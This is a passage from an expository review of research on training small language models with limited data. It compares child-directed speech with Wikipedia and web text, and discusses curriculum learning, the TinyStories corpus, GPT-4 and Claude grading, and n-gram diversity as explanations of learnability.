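In English, the choice of training text made no difference on BLiMP, where both causal models scored 61 and both masked models scored 59. On Zorro, the causal model trained on speech scored 76 and the one trained on Wikipedia scored 69, partly because the speech model did better on constructions involving questions. The masked models scored 66 with speech and 67 with Wikipedia. Models trained on Wikipedia scored clearly higher on CLAMS, which tests subject-verb agreement in several languages. For causal models, the difference was 11 points in English, 16 in French and 12 in German.

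CLAMS may be unfair to speech, however, because its sentences are about authors and surgeons. "Author" occurs 673 times in the English Wikipedia corpus but only twice in the speech to children. The researchers therefore built a new test, FIT-CLAMS, in these steps:

1. They kept only nouns and verbs that occur in both corpora.
2. They sorted the words of each corpus into ten bands, from rare to frequent.
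3. They picked a noun and a verb from each band, so that the test covers the whole range of frequencies.
4. They built one set of sentences from the word frequencies in speech to children and another from those in Wikipedia, and tested every model on both.

Each pair keeps the verb and changes the subject, as in "The baker sings" and "The bakers sings". The score for a pair is

Δ = ln P("sings" after "the baker") − ln P("sings" after "the bakers"),

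and the model passes if Δ is above zero. If it gives "sings" a probability of 0.4% after "the baker" and 0.1% after "the bakers" (invented figures), Δ is 1.39. Since both probabilities belong to the same word, the overall frequency of "sings" largely cancels out.

| Training text | Source of the test words | English | French | German |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech to children | speech to children | 63 | 78 | 73 |
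| Speech to children | Wikipedia | 63 | 67 | 69 |
| Wikipedia | speech to children | 72 | 86 | 83 |
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 75 | 88 | 82 |

Even on words chosen to suit the speech-trained models, the Wikipedia models lead by 8 to 10 points, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't be the main reason for their advantage on agreement. But the test covers only one grammatical rule, with at most ten nouns and ten verbs per language, and all the subjects are nouns. Adults talking to small children often use "you", "it" or "that" as the subject instead, so their speech probably contains fewer examples of the pattern tested. This would be a disadvantage for learning agreement, but we can infer little from it about other rules.

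The researchers suggest a more general explanation, which is that a model has limited room to store text, so it can memorise much of a repetitive corpus but has to learn rules from a varied one. As support, they report that the Δ scores of models that did better on the test tended to depend less on word frequency, though the correlation was weak (−0.34) and not statistically significant.

Other comparisons have favored child-directed speech. According to Padovani and colleagues, Salhan and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on CHILDES beat models trained on Wikipedia in French, German, Chinese and Japanese. The conflicting results for French and German remain unexplained.

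### Writing sentences instead of judging them

Children use language long before they master its grammar, and minimal pairs don't test whether a model can produce a sentence. Bunzeck and Zarrieß tested this ability in five causal models of 135 million parameters, each trained for three epochs on 10 million words. They gave the models 100 sentence openings, such as "I like to play with my", and had another language model judge whether each completed sentence was acceptable. Half of the openings came from children's speech and half from educational web pages, and none was a frequent opening in the training text.

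| Training text | Acceptable, children's openings | Acceptable, web openings | BLiMP | Zorro | MultiBLiMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech to children | 92.8% | 44.1% | 63.7 | 73.8 | 58.6 |
| TinyDialogues | 91.4% | 61.8% | 61.3 | 68.8 | 57.4 |
| BabyLM mixture | 80.9% | 37.5% | 67.4 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Web text, sentences of up to six words | 59.9% | 38.2% | 61.9 | 68.7 | 52.9 |
| Educational web text | 44.1% | 21.1% | 68.0 | 76.6 | 91.0 |

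MultiBLiMP is another agreement test, built from real sentences. The model trained on ordinary web text scores far higher than the others on it and has the highest BLiMP score, but it is the worst at completing sentences. It does worse than the model trained on speech to children even when the openings come from web pages. After a tenth of the training, the speech model already completed "I like to play with my" with "toys", while the web model completed it with "be a few of the world".

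Part of the speech model's lead comes from its shorter sentences. The web model's sentences ran to 15–20 words, which left more room for mistakes, and the judge gave no credit for complex content. Sentence length can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on short web sentences still did much worse than the speech model. But that model's corpus had 341,000 different words, against 25,000 in TinyDialogues, so a small vocabulary may matter more than short sentences. Repeated sentence frames could have the same effect, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

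These results are consistent with Wikipedia's advantage on agreement. Repetition can help a model learn a few common patterns quickly and well, but make it less likely to learn the rules needed for rarer sentences.

An experiment on verb meanings also found an advantage for conversational text, though not specifically for speech to children. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models on 10 million tokens each of speech to children, adult conversation, written English from many genres, and Wikipedia. They then tested whether the models could tell real sentences from copies with the wrong main verb, such as "try" in place of "sit". When they shuffled the words within every training sentence, accuracy for speech to children fell by 13 points from 92.9%. It fell by about the same amount for adult conversation, and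 by 1 to 3 points more for the two written sources.

They conclude that the advantage may come from conversation in general. The advantage is small, and sentence length may explain some of it. Sentences spoken to children in this corpus average fewer than five tokens, so shuffling the words in a sentence leaves most of them close to their original neighbours.

### Conversation and repeated messages

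Most training programs treat a transcript as separate sentences, which loses the link between a question and its answer. Feng and colleagues tested how much that link matters by shuffling the turns within each conversation. Shuffling CHILDES lowered GPT-2's Zorro score from 78.3 to 77.3 and RoBERTa's from 58.4 to 56.0, and it reduced word similarity scores more. Shuffling TinyDialogues had hardly any effect. CHILDES turns average about 4 words and TinyDialogues turns about 13, so the meaning of a CHILDES turn probably depends more on the turns around it.

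Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a model only on dialogue. They split 10 million words of CHILDES into groups of three consecutive turns, labelled by speaker, and used them to train a causal model with 135 million parameters for ten epochs. The model scored well below a standard baseline on grammar, with 56.1 against 72.2 on BLiMP and 65.5 against 77.7 on Zorro. It was better than the baseline at distinguishing a child's actual reply from a random reply of the same length, with 64.3% against 58.1%.

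The researchers then tried to make the model more communicative. In one method they fine-tuned it on 18,000 pairs of real and random replies, which raised its score at picking the real reply to 68.4%. The test used the same kind of pairs, so some of the gain may come from practice at the task. In the other method the model wrote replies and received rewards based on a larger model's answers or ratings. This lowered the reply score slightly. Neither method raised the BLiMP score by more than 0.3 points.

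Conversation with children also contains "variation sets", in which an adult repeats a message in different words: "Put the cup on the table. Can you put it on the table? On the table, that's right." A learner might infer sentence structure from which parts move and which stay together. To test this, Haga, Fukatsu and colleagues (2024) mixed 10 million words of shuffled speech to children with paraphrases by GPT-4o mini for their BabyLM entry. They trained GPT-2 on each mixture, with the share of generated variation sets ranging from 0 to 100%.

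When all the paraphrases of a message were joined into one training example, the BLiMP score fell from 60.8 with no variation sets to 57.8 with only variation sets, although scores on the fine-tuning tasks rose by up to 1.7 points. When the paraphrases were put in successive training steps, so that the model adjusted its parameters between them, the BLiMP score rose to 61.6. The average over all the tests rose from 58.9 to 59.6 at best.

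*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), the organisers' report, cites this as evidence that variation sets can help, though how they help remains unclear. A rough check is possible because Haga and colleagues also trained a model on a reshuffled copy of every mixture. For the mixture without variation sets, both versions are speech in random order, yet their averages differ by 0.4 points. The best gain among several mixtures was 0.7 points, which is not much larger.

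Unlike real variation sets, the generated ones consist of full sentences, without the fragments and interruptions that parents mix in. In real speech, variation sets make up at most about half of what adults say. The experiment gives little support to the idea that variation sets make speech to children good training text, but it didn't test natural ones.

### From simple to complex

Adults gradually use longer sentences as a child grows, so the order of the speech could matter as well as its content. A planned order of training text is called a curriculum. To test the natural order, Feng and colleagues divided the CHILDES conversations into five sections by the children's ages and trained GPT-2 on each section ten times before moving to the next. The model scored 75.6 on Zorro when it started with the youngest children, 77.6 when it started with the oldest, and 76.9 in random order. These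 differences are hardly larger than those between repeated runs, and the natural order didn't score higher than the others.

Opper and colleagues got small gains by starting with simple text and adding harder text in stages. Each stage kept all the earlier text, because models tend to forget simple text once they move on from it. On BLiMP, this order beat random sampling by 1 point on the BabyLM corpus and by 1.4 points on the corpus with less speech. On the BabyLM corpus, the reverse order scored 1.2 points lower than random sampling.

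They attribute the small gain on the BabyLM corpus to the fact that most of its lines are speech, so the model already sees plenty of simple text in random order. In a separate test, a model trained only on the corpus's transcribed speech outperformed one trained only on its written text throughout a short training run. This is some of the better evidence for spoken text, but much of that "speech" is film subtitles, and a longer run might have ended differently.

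Other teams in the BabyLM Challenge had little success with orders they designed by hand. *CLIMB* (2023) describes three kinds of curriculum for training on 10 million words. One restricted the vocabulary early in training, another varied the order of the text, and the third began with the easier task of predicting a word's class. None consistently beat the team's own baseline, but careful choices of model design and training settings helped substantially. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* describes an entry by Steuer and colleagues in which several orders did no better than shuffling. Bazin and colleagues list further attempts based on sentence length, variety of vocabulary and depth of sentence structure, which also brought no consistent improvement.

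A sentence that looks simple to a person may not be easy for a model, so some researchers let the model choose the order. Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, first trained a model on the text in random order and saved copies of it along the way. For each document z, they calculated the gradient g(z), the direction in which the document would push the model's parameters. They then compared it with the gradients of all the other documents:

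influence(z) = average over all documents z′ of cos(g(z), g(z′)).

The cosine is 1 if two documents push the parameters in the same direction, 0 if their effects are unrelated, and −1 if they push in opposite directions. Typical documents therefore have high influence, and unusual ones have low influence. The researchers sorted the corpus by these scores and trained a new model on it.

One of these orders, based on rising influence, raised RoBERTa's average over BabyLM's tests from 46.6 to 55.3 on the standard 10-million-word corpus. Falling influence raised the average of the best Llama model, a causal model, from 54.1 to 58.4. These gains are larger than those from most hand-made orders, and Bazin and colleagues report that model-driven strategies also made a substantial difference in the third BabyLM Challenge.

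The reason the orders worked is less clear. If models benefit from starting with easy text, rising and falling influence should have opposite effects, but neither was consistently better. RoBERTa also gained about 10 points when high- and low-influence text alternated, and nearly 12 from a hand-made order that began with speech to children. Only two of its 39 ordered runs did worse than random order. This suggests RoBERTa's random-order run on this corpus went unusually badly, which would inflate every gain measured against it. The researchers trained each combination only once, so we can't confirm this. Llama's gain of 4 points is easier to believe, since some of its orders lowered performance by up to 5 points.

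The method also needs a complete training run before the main one, so a fairer test would give the random-order model the same extra computing. Even a real gain would do little to explain why adults simplify their speech, because nobody can choose the first words a child hears by studying how that child has already learned from them.

### Do models and children learn differently?

Bazin and colleagues argue that if a language model learned syntax the way a child does, bringing its training text closer to a child's experience should affect its grammar scores. Across the studies they reviewed, neither the share of child-directed speech nor the share of transcribed speech had a consistent effect. They infer that children and language models are computationally distinct.

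They estimate that speech to children made up only about 10% of the training text of the winner of the second BabyLM Challenge. The winner of the third challenge's 10-million-word track used none. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, scores did not drop notably as the corpus grew from 10 to 50 million words and the share of speech to children fell from 40% to 18%. But those models did better with a child-oriented mixture than with Wikipedia.

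Feng and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2024. Neither the order nor the content of speech to children gave their models a special advantage, so they thought children were more likely to benefit from a more efficient way of learning than from better data.

The inference depends on what child-directed speech does for children, which is less certain than it sounds. A 2024 review by Kempe, Ota and Schaeffler, cited in both papers led by Padovani that compare such speech with other text, found evidence of benefits to children largely in areas such as speech melody and telling registers apart. Bazin and colleagues themselves note that children of the Tsimane, a people in Bolivia, hear very little speech addressed to them. If children learn grammar equally well without such speech, a model that gains nothing from it resembles children in this respect.

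Bazin and colleagues reply that a young child's linguistic environment consists entirely of speech, so at least the share of speech in the corpus should matter. But we don't know how children would do if they learned language from written text such as encyclopedia articles, so we can't say that the models respond to it differently than children would.

"No consistent effect" also covers some large effects in opposite directions. In the three-language study, models trained on speech to children scored 8 to 10 points lower on agreement, even with suitable words. Bunzeck and Zarrieß's models produced acceptable sentences from children's openings twice as often when trained on such speech. Bazin and colleagues restricted their review to tests of syntax, mostly minimal pairs. These tests measure knowledge of full sentences with noun subjects and several clauses, which are more common in writing.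 A four-year-old who speaks fluently in short sentences might also do poorly on them.

Transcripts leave out much of what makes speech to children special. Adults exaggerate their intonation, point at things, wait for an answer and talk about what the child is looking at. A child hears "Where's the ball?" while seeing a ball and wanting it, but a model gets only the words. Bazin and colleagues suggest that children may be sensitive to something that language models can't capture, such as whether the speaker is their caretaker. They count this as a computational difference, but it could equally be a difference in input, since the same learning method might give different results if the missing information were restored.

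Attempts to restore the parts of a child's situation that transcripts leave out have had limited success so far. Padovani and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Gelderloos, Chrupała and Alishahi trained models to link recorded speech to meaning. Speech to children may have made the early stages easier, but models trained on speech to adults generalised better in the end. Reward-based training gave the dialogue model a crude form of interaction but did not improve its grammar. Neither experiment comes close to a child's situation, in which sound, sight, intention and reply arrive together.

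Bazin and colleagues also argue more directly that children process syntax much as adults do by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words, while the best BabyLM models still score below humans on grammar tests after reading 100 million words several times over. This is stronger evidence that children and models differ, because it doesn't depend on assuming how adults should talk to children. It still can't show whether the difference lies in how children learn or in everything they perceive along with the words.

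## How did TinyStories make very small models fluent?

Bunzeck and Zarrieß found that a small model trained on speech to children can finish a simple sentence. Writing a whole story is harder, because the model has to keep track of characters and events over several paragraphs. In 2023, models with 125 million parameters, such as GPT-2 small, could rarely write consistent text beyond a few words, even after extensive training on ordinary text.

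Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, considered two explanations for why very small models failed to write fluent English. The language might be too complicated for models of that size, or ordinary training text might cover too many subjects, since a model trained on Wikipedia has to store a huge number of facts as well as learn how sentences work. To distinguish between these explanations, they had larger models write text with normal grammar and some everyday reasoning but a much narrower range of subjects.

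### Two million stories from random words

Eldan and Li collected about 1,500 basic words that a three- or four-year-old might know and sorted them into nouns, verbs and adjectives. They then prompted GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to write stories of a few short paragraphs in words that a three-year-old would understand. Each prompt included a random noun, verb and adjective from the list and some random story features, such as dialogue, a plot twist, a moral or a bad ending. One published prompt included the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", and specified dialogue and a bad ending. GPT-3.5 wrote a story about a girl who decorates her room in an ancient house, and then a thunderstorm brings the roof down on her decorations.

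The random words add variety. When simply asked for children's stories, these models produce very repetitive results, even at a high temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random. Three random words push each story towards a different plot. If the list divided evenly into 500 words of each kind, it would give 125 million combinations, about 60 for every story in the corpus.

This varied the content more than the wording. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) found the phrase "once upon a time" in 59% of the stories. The vocabulary also went beyond the 1,500 words on the list, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 added others. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) reports about 29,000 different tokens in the corpus. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) found many complex words, some spelling mistakes and stray symbols.

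A second version, TinyStories-Instruct, puts instructions before each story. They can include words to use, features the story should have, a sentence it must contain and a short plot summary, with a random selection of these for each story. A model trained on this version can write a story that follows such instructions.

### Scores by width and depth

Most of Eldan and Li's models had between 1 and 35 million parameters, and each of these trained in at most 30 hours on a single graphics card. The models differed in width (how many numbers represent each token) and depth (the number of layers). GPT-4 graded the models' stories out of 10.

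| Model | Width | Layers | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyStories, 1M parameters | 64 | 8 | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
| TinyStories, 2.5M | 128 | 8 | 7.23 | 7.10 | 5.97 |
| TinyStories, 8.3M | 256 | 8 | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
| TinyStories, 28M | 512 | 8 | 8.34 | 8.95 | 6.85 |
| TinyStories, 33M | 768 | 4 | 8.43 | 9.01 | 6.89 |
| TinyStories, 21M | 1,024 | 1 | 7.77 | 7.47 | 6.36 |
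| GPT-2 small, 125M | – | – | 5.40 | 4.32 | 3.70 |
| GPT-2 large, 774M | – | – | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

The 8.3-million-parameter model has the same width and depth as BabyBERTa, and it outscored a version of GPT-2 more than 90 times its size. Grammar needed the fewest parameters. Doubling the width from 64 to 128 raised the grammar score by about 1 point and the consistency score by more than 2.5. Even the best models scored well below GPT-4 on creativity.

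Depth mattered most for following instructions. At a width of 768, the score for this rose from 5.81 with one layer to 7.97 with two, while six more layers added only 0.39. This is likely because each layer lets a token collect information from earlier tokens once, so a one-layer model can't use the result of one lookup to guide another.

Eldan and Li also suggest that width matters more for factual knowledge and depth for keeping track of the story. The one-layer model got some everyday facts right but failed every tracking test, such as identifying which characters were present. The narrowest model got no facts right but passed several tracking tests. The 28-million-parameter model answered correctly that cows can't fly but gave English as the language the French speak. The evidence is thin because there were only nine factual prompts and six tracking prompts.

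Finke and colleagues count 68 million parameters in the released TinyStories "33M" model. Much of the difference lies in the table that represents each token in the vocabulary, which covers about 50,000 tokens, although Eldan and Li report using only the 10,000 most common.

### One story, six endings

In one published prompt, a girl called Lucy climbs a ladder to see what is on top of a wall. The ladder falls, leaving her stuck, and a park ranger notices her and shouts. The table summarises how six models continued the story. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on web pages.

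| Model | Continuation | Grammar | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1M, 8 layers | Lucy offers to help, and the two go to the park for fun. | 6 | 2 |
| 2.5M, 8 layers | They climb up the ladder until they reach the bottom. | 5 | 3 |
| 8.3M, 8 layers | The ranger helps Lucy reach the top, where she already is. | 7 | 5 |
| 28M, 8 layers | Lucy explains that the ladder fell, and the ranger lifts her down. | 9 | 9 |
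| 21M, 1 layer | Lucy climbs the ladder and rescues Lucy. | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-2 XL | The ranger offers help, then somebody climbs a rock and a cliff and reaches the top. | – | – |

GPT-2 XL's version is the hardest to follow and contains a non-word, "herassador". But the test favours the small models, because Eldan and Li wrote the prompts in the style of the training stories, and the small models were trained only on those stories. GPT-2 XL has to infer from a few sentences what kind of document it is continuing, and it sometimes gets this wrong. For example, it continued a story about a talking pumpkin with what reads like an interview with an athlete. The small models would presumably have done much worse than GPT-2 XL if the prompts had been news reports or recipes. A fairer test would fine-tune GPT-2 XL on the stories first.

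TinyStories shows that a few million parameters are enough for simple, mostly grammatical English, so the basic rules of English can't be why a model with 125 million parameters fails to write fluently after training on ordinary text. The breadth of ordinary text is a more likely cause, though the stories differ from it in several other ways.

### Checks for copying

A small model could also appear fluent by reciting its training text. To test for this, Eldan and Li cut 100 training stories off after roughly 40% and had the models write new endings. They then compared each new ending with other texts:

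overlap = word pairs in the new ending that also occur in the other text ÷ all word pairs in the new ending.

"The dog ran home" contains three pairs of adjacent words: "the dog", "dog ran" and "ran home". If another text contains only the first pair, the overlap is one third.

Most new endings had little overlap with the original ones, and even the closest story in the corpus was usually quite different. Most four- and five-word sequences in the new endings didn't occur anywhere in the training text. This rules out copying whole stories or changing only the names.

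Low overlap with the training stories doesn't rule out reused plots. In one example, a boy annoys a girl by pointing a toy laser at her doll. The training story closest to the model's ending had an overlap of only 0.29, but it also features a girl with a doll and a boy who annoys her, in this case by blowing a horn. Eldan and Li acknowledge that their models may be filling in plot templates, which is almost impossible to measure.

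Eldan and Li also removed every entry from TinyStories-Instruct that combined a word list with a summary, then asked a model trained on the rest to write stories that fit both. In the published example, the model had to use the words "come", "road" and "sad" in a story about a bus that is friends with a car and has an operation to make it faster. The model used all three words and included the friendship, but left out the operation.

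Pearce and colleagues later found that about 15% of the training stories were duplicates and that about 30% of the validation stories also appeared in the training set. Validation loss on the original files may therefore partly measure memorization, so they removed the duplicates and split the stories into new training and validation sets. Eldan and Li's handwritten prompts avoid this problem.

### GPT-4 as the grader

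The main scores come from about 50 handwritten story openings, most of which stop mid-sentence. The model being tested writes ten endings for each. GPT-4 is given the opening and an ending, and the prompt says that a student wrote the ending. GPT-4 comments on the writing, then marks it and guesses the student's age.

GPT-4's marks for individual stories can be strange, such as the 7 out of 10 for consistency when Lucy rescues herself. Averaging over about 500 endings helps, but small differences are still hard to interpret. At a width of 768, for example, increasing the depth from 8 to 12 layers lowered the grammar score from 8.62 to 8.30. GPT-4 also wrote some of the training stories, so it may give higher marks to endings that resemble its own writing. Eldan and Li report no comparison with human graders.

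A different grader gave much lower marks. *BERTtime Stories* (Theodoropoulos, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2024) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade the released 33-million-parameter model on 44 of the openings. The model scored 6.24 for grammar, 5.73 for creativity and 4.70 for consistency. GPT-4 had given 8.43, 6.89 and 9.01 to a model of the same width and depth. The marks are therefore useful for comparing models under the same grader and prompts, but they are a poor measure of a story's absolute quality.

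### Few parameters or few words?

TinyStories is a large corpus for this field. *Programming Assignment 1*, the dataset page for a university course that uses it, lists 2,119,719 training stories and 466.9 million tokens. Theodoropoulos and colleagues put it at about 373 million words, which fits Finke and colleagues' measured average of 175 words per story. A second version, written by GPT-4 alone, has about 440 million words.

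The first version of the TinyStories dataset is about 75 times the size of BabyBERTa's corpus and nearly four times BabyLM's larger budget. BabyLM estimates that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, so a child would need between 53 and 187 years to hear as much. The 2023 results show that a model with few parameters can become fluent, but not that it can do so when trained on little text.

Theodoropoulos and colleagues tested the second possibility by training models on parts of the second version. Each model had four layers, a width of 768 and about 41 million parameters. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade the stories the models wrote, and a reduced version of BLiMP to test the models' grammar.

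| Words of stories | Grammar mark | Consistency mark | BLiMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 4.56 | 3.37 | 55.5 |
| 10 million | 5.31 | 3.98 | 58.4 |
| 25 million | 6.00 | 4.55 | 59.9 |
| 50 million | 6.01 | 4.54 | 62.8 |
| 100 million | 6.17 | 4.78 | 64.8 |
| 440 million | 5.88 | 4.49 | 64.6 |

The model wrote about as well when trained on 25 million words as on 440 million. A child may hear 25 million words by age six, so a model can learn to write these stories with both few words and few parameters. Below 25 million words, the marks fall clearly. For example, the model trained on 10 million words wrote about a tiger that suddenly turned into a tiger.

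But the models were trained on the same words many times. The published settings imply that every model was trained on up to 5.9 billion tokens, whatever the size of its corpus. That is several hundred passes over the smallest corpus, far more than BabyLM now allows. GPT-4, which wrote the stories, had also been trained on vastly more text.

BLiMP scores kept rising up to 100 million words, long after the story marks had levelled off. In *Data Efficient Pre-training for Language Models*, Paraskeva, van Duijn and colleagues (2025) also found a limit to how much grammar models learn from the stories. They trained models of 17, 58 and 91 million parameters on samples of 2 to 160 million tokens from TinyStories and from BabyLM's mixed corpus. With TinyStories, BLiMP scores levelled off at around 64 million tokens. At 160 million tokens, the three models scored 61 to 63 with TinyStories and 71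 to 73 with BabyLM's text.

Models trained on the two corpora had much closer scores after fine-tuning on seven tasks, including judging whether a review is positive and whether two questions mean the same thing. The largest models averaged about 69 with TinyStories and 70 with BabyLM's text. The labelled examples used in fine-tuning may make up for some of what the stories lack.

A model that writes fluent stories may still be a poor source of training text for other models. Theodoropoulos and colleagues trained a masked model on 5 million words of TinyStories and 5 million from BabyLM, and it scored 62.6 on BLiMP. When they added story endings written by a model trained on 5 million words, the score ranged from 61.0 to 63.2, depending on how they generated and mixed the endings. At ten times the scale, the best addition raised the score from 65.5 to 66.6.

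### A test bed for new methods

Researchers now use TinyStories mainly to test ideas without a large training run, because a small model trained on it produces readable stories. Teachers use it for the same reason, and the students on the course mentioned above build a language model and train it on the stories.

Many of these experiments compare model designs. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) compares three designs, each with 10.94 million parameters, after one pass over 500,000 stories. *Dynamical Memory Transformer* (2026) also compares three designs, at about 10 million parameters. Its search for good training settings used 240 models in one stage and 60 versions of each design in a later one. Such a search would be too expensive with models of commercial size.

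Other researchers use the stories to study how models learn. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tests a way to trace a model's behaviour back to individual training examples. The model first trains on about 459 million tokens of stories, then on only 2,048 further passages, so there are few examples to trace. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) uses only stories made up entirely of the corpus's 3,000 most common tokens, and compares the associations in a trained model with those its theory predicts.

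The corpus is also popular in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Eldan and Li found that individual neurons, the smallest units of a network, often had recognisable roles in their 1-million-parameter model. One responded to pronouns used as subjects, and another to the first mention of the main character. The two neurons they examined in GPT-2 XL had no apparent role.

Small models are easier to study partly because they can do less. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), the neurons of a five-layer model trained on the stories specialise in sentence patterns, the states of characters and simple storytelling conventions. A model of this size can't reason abstractly, draw on world knowledge or make connections across long texts, so researchers can't use it to study how larger models do these things.

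Researchers have also adapted the recipe to other languages. *Regional Tiny Stories* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to write stories in Hindi, Marathi and Bengali in order to compare languages and tokenizers. *Multilingual TinyStories* (2026) covers 17 South Asian languages with about 133,000 stories and 94 million tokens in total. Its Manipuri stories average only 15 tokens, compared with several hundred in most of the other languages, which suggests a fault in the text or the tokenizer.

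Flaws in the English corpus can affect experiments too. Finke and colleagues examined a one-layer model trained on TinyStories and found that its strongest link between two tokens led from the start of a text to "once". Another 6–10% of its unusually strong links involved stray symbols. They created a replacement, SimpleStories, with about 2 million stories each in English and Japanese. Each prompt specifies how the story should begin, and the most common four-word phrase in the English stories occurs in only 7.5% of them.

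Models trained on SimpleStories got higher scores from GPT-4o-mini than the released 33-million-parameter TinyStories model, but much of the improvement came from a tokenizer fitted to the new corpus. With the same model design, this tokenizer raised the coherence score by 26.7 points out of 100 compared with GPT-2's tokenizer. Finke and colleagues didn't make a similar tokenizer for TinyStories, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the stories themselves.

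## Why are generated children's stories easy to learn from?

TinyStories differs from ordinary web text in at least four ways. Its words are simple, its sentences are short, its stories keep to a few subjects and plots, and two related models wrote all of them in much the same style. Eldan and Li thought web text was too large and diverse for small models, but their experiments didn't show which of these differences mattered. Other researchers have tended to credit the simple language, often comparing the models to children. *Readability ≠ Learnability* (Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2025) tested this explanation by generating stories in a similar way but with much harder words.

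### The same recipe for adult readers

They first remade TinyStories with the original type of prompt and Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. For a second collection, LlamaTales-GRE, they kept the format and the random story features but asked for fiction suited to college graduates. The three random words in each prompt came from the kind of vocabulary tested in the GRE, an American exam for graduate school applicants. They used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, as a sample of ordinary text. Each corpus has about 1 billion tokens.

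| | TinyStories | LlamaTales-Jr (children) | LlamaTales-GRE (adults) | FineWeb-Edu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US school grade needed to read it | 2.4 | 2.2 | 9.6 | 10.7 |
| Nodes in an average sentence's grammar tree | 20 | 17 | 42 | 38 |
| Different words | 64,000 | 150,000 | 320,000 | 5.1 million |
| Different four-token sequences | 88 million | 110 million | 161 million | 574 million |
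| Perplexity for larger models | 3.9 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 9.3 |
| Coherence, out of 100 | 90.1 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 77.4 |

Perplexity expresses prediction error as a number of equally likely tokens to choose from, so lower perplexity means more predictable text. The coherence scores come from Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model in the same family as the one that wrote the stories.

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick trained models of 262,000 to 33 million parameters, excluding vocabulary tables, on each corpus for ten epochs. Each model then continued 1,000 held-out passages from a corpus, and Llama 3.1 70B scored the continuations. On adult stories, the 33-million-parameter model trained on such stories scored about as high as Llama 3.1 70B. It did as well on its own kind of text as the models trained on children's stories did on theirs. Models trained on web pages did much worse. A tiny model therefore doesn't need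 simple words and short sentences to write coherently.

Children's stories don't seem to speed up learning either. The model trained on adult stories scored above 85 after one epoch, while those trained on children's stories started lower and caught up over later epochs. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick found the same pattern across model sizes. Part of the early lead may come from the grader, which also scored the adult training stories higher than the children's stories.

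One epoch is also 1 billion tokens, far more than BabyLM's budgets. A small vocabulary could still help in a corpus of 10 million words, where many of the rarer adult words would appear once or not at all, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Counting repeated phrases

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick's own explanation is that generated stories are statistically simple: the same sequences of tokens keep coming back, so a small model has fewer patterns to learn. They measure this with n-gram diversity. An n-gram is a run of n words or tokens, and the usual formula is

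n-gram diversity = number of different n-grams ÷ number of all n-grams.

The table applies it to pairs of words (n = 2) in three invented texts, ignoring punctuation.

| Text | Different pairs | All pairs | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tim saw a dog. Tim saw a cat. | 5 | 7 | 0.71 |
| Ignatius espied a wolfhound. Ignatius espied a marmoset. | 5 | 7 | 0.71 |
| Tim saw a dog. Rain fell all night. | 7 | 7 | 1.00 |

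The text about Ignatius is the hardest to read but repeats as much as the first one. The text about the rain is easy to read and repeats nothing. Longer texts repeat more, so researchers have to compare samples of equal length. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick counted how many different n-grams appeared in samples of 100 million tokens.

They then calculated a "learnability ratio", the coherence of a model's output divided by the coherence of its training text. If the training text scores 94.4 and the output scores 85, the ratio is 0.90. The ratio was close to 1 for models trained on generated corpora and much lower for models trained on web text, which contains many more distinct three-token sequences.

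This is good evidence against readability as the explanation, since the adult stories and FineWeb-Edu are about equally hard to read. It is weaker evidence for n-gram diversity. The corpora fall into two groups, generated text and web text, and any other difference between the groups would also fit the results. Within the generated group, lower diversity does not seem to go with faster learning. The adult stories have almost twice as many different four-token sequences as TinyStories, yet models trained on them became coherent sooner.

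Perplexity may be a better guide to how easy a text is to learn from than counts of repeated phrases. The adult stories have more than twice the vocabulary of the children's stories but are almost as predictable, with a perplexity of 5.5 against 5.2. One of the three models used to measure perplexity is a version of the model that wrote both collections, which may have lowered both figures.

### Few subjects or a uniform style?

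Generated stories could be predictable because they cover few subjects or because language models write in a uniform way. Both are true of the adult stories. Two of the published examples are set in a "mystical realm" with an invented name, and both use the phrase "where the skies raged with perpetual", followed by storms in one story and twilight in the other.

Newer models also reuse the same words across stories. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 11 words occur in 88.3% of them. These include names such as Elias and Mara, and occupations such as clockmaker. The words are not common in published literature or pretraining text, but Hamilton and Mimno found them in preference data, the examples of better and worse answers that developers use after pretraining.

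Other kinds of generated text are also more uniform than human writing. Bunzeck and Padovani cite a 2025 study by Ju and colleagues, who had models continue Wikipedia articles, news and answers to questions. On most measures of sentence structure, the models' versions varied less than the human originals, and they had fewer unusual sentences. Bunzeck and Padovani also found that TinyDialogues, the GPT-4 conversations that Feng and colleagues used as training text, is more orderly than real conversation. Neighbouring turns scored 0.49 for similarity in meaning in generated dialogue with two-year-olds and 0.30 in real dialogue with toddlers, where 1 means identical.

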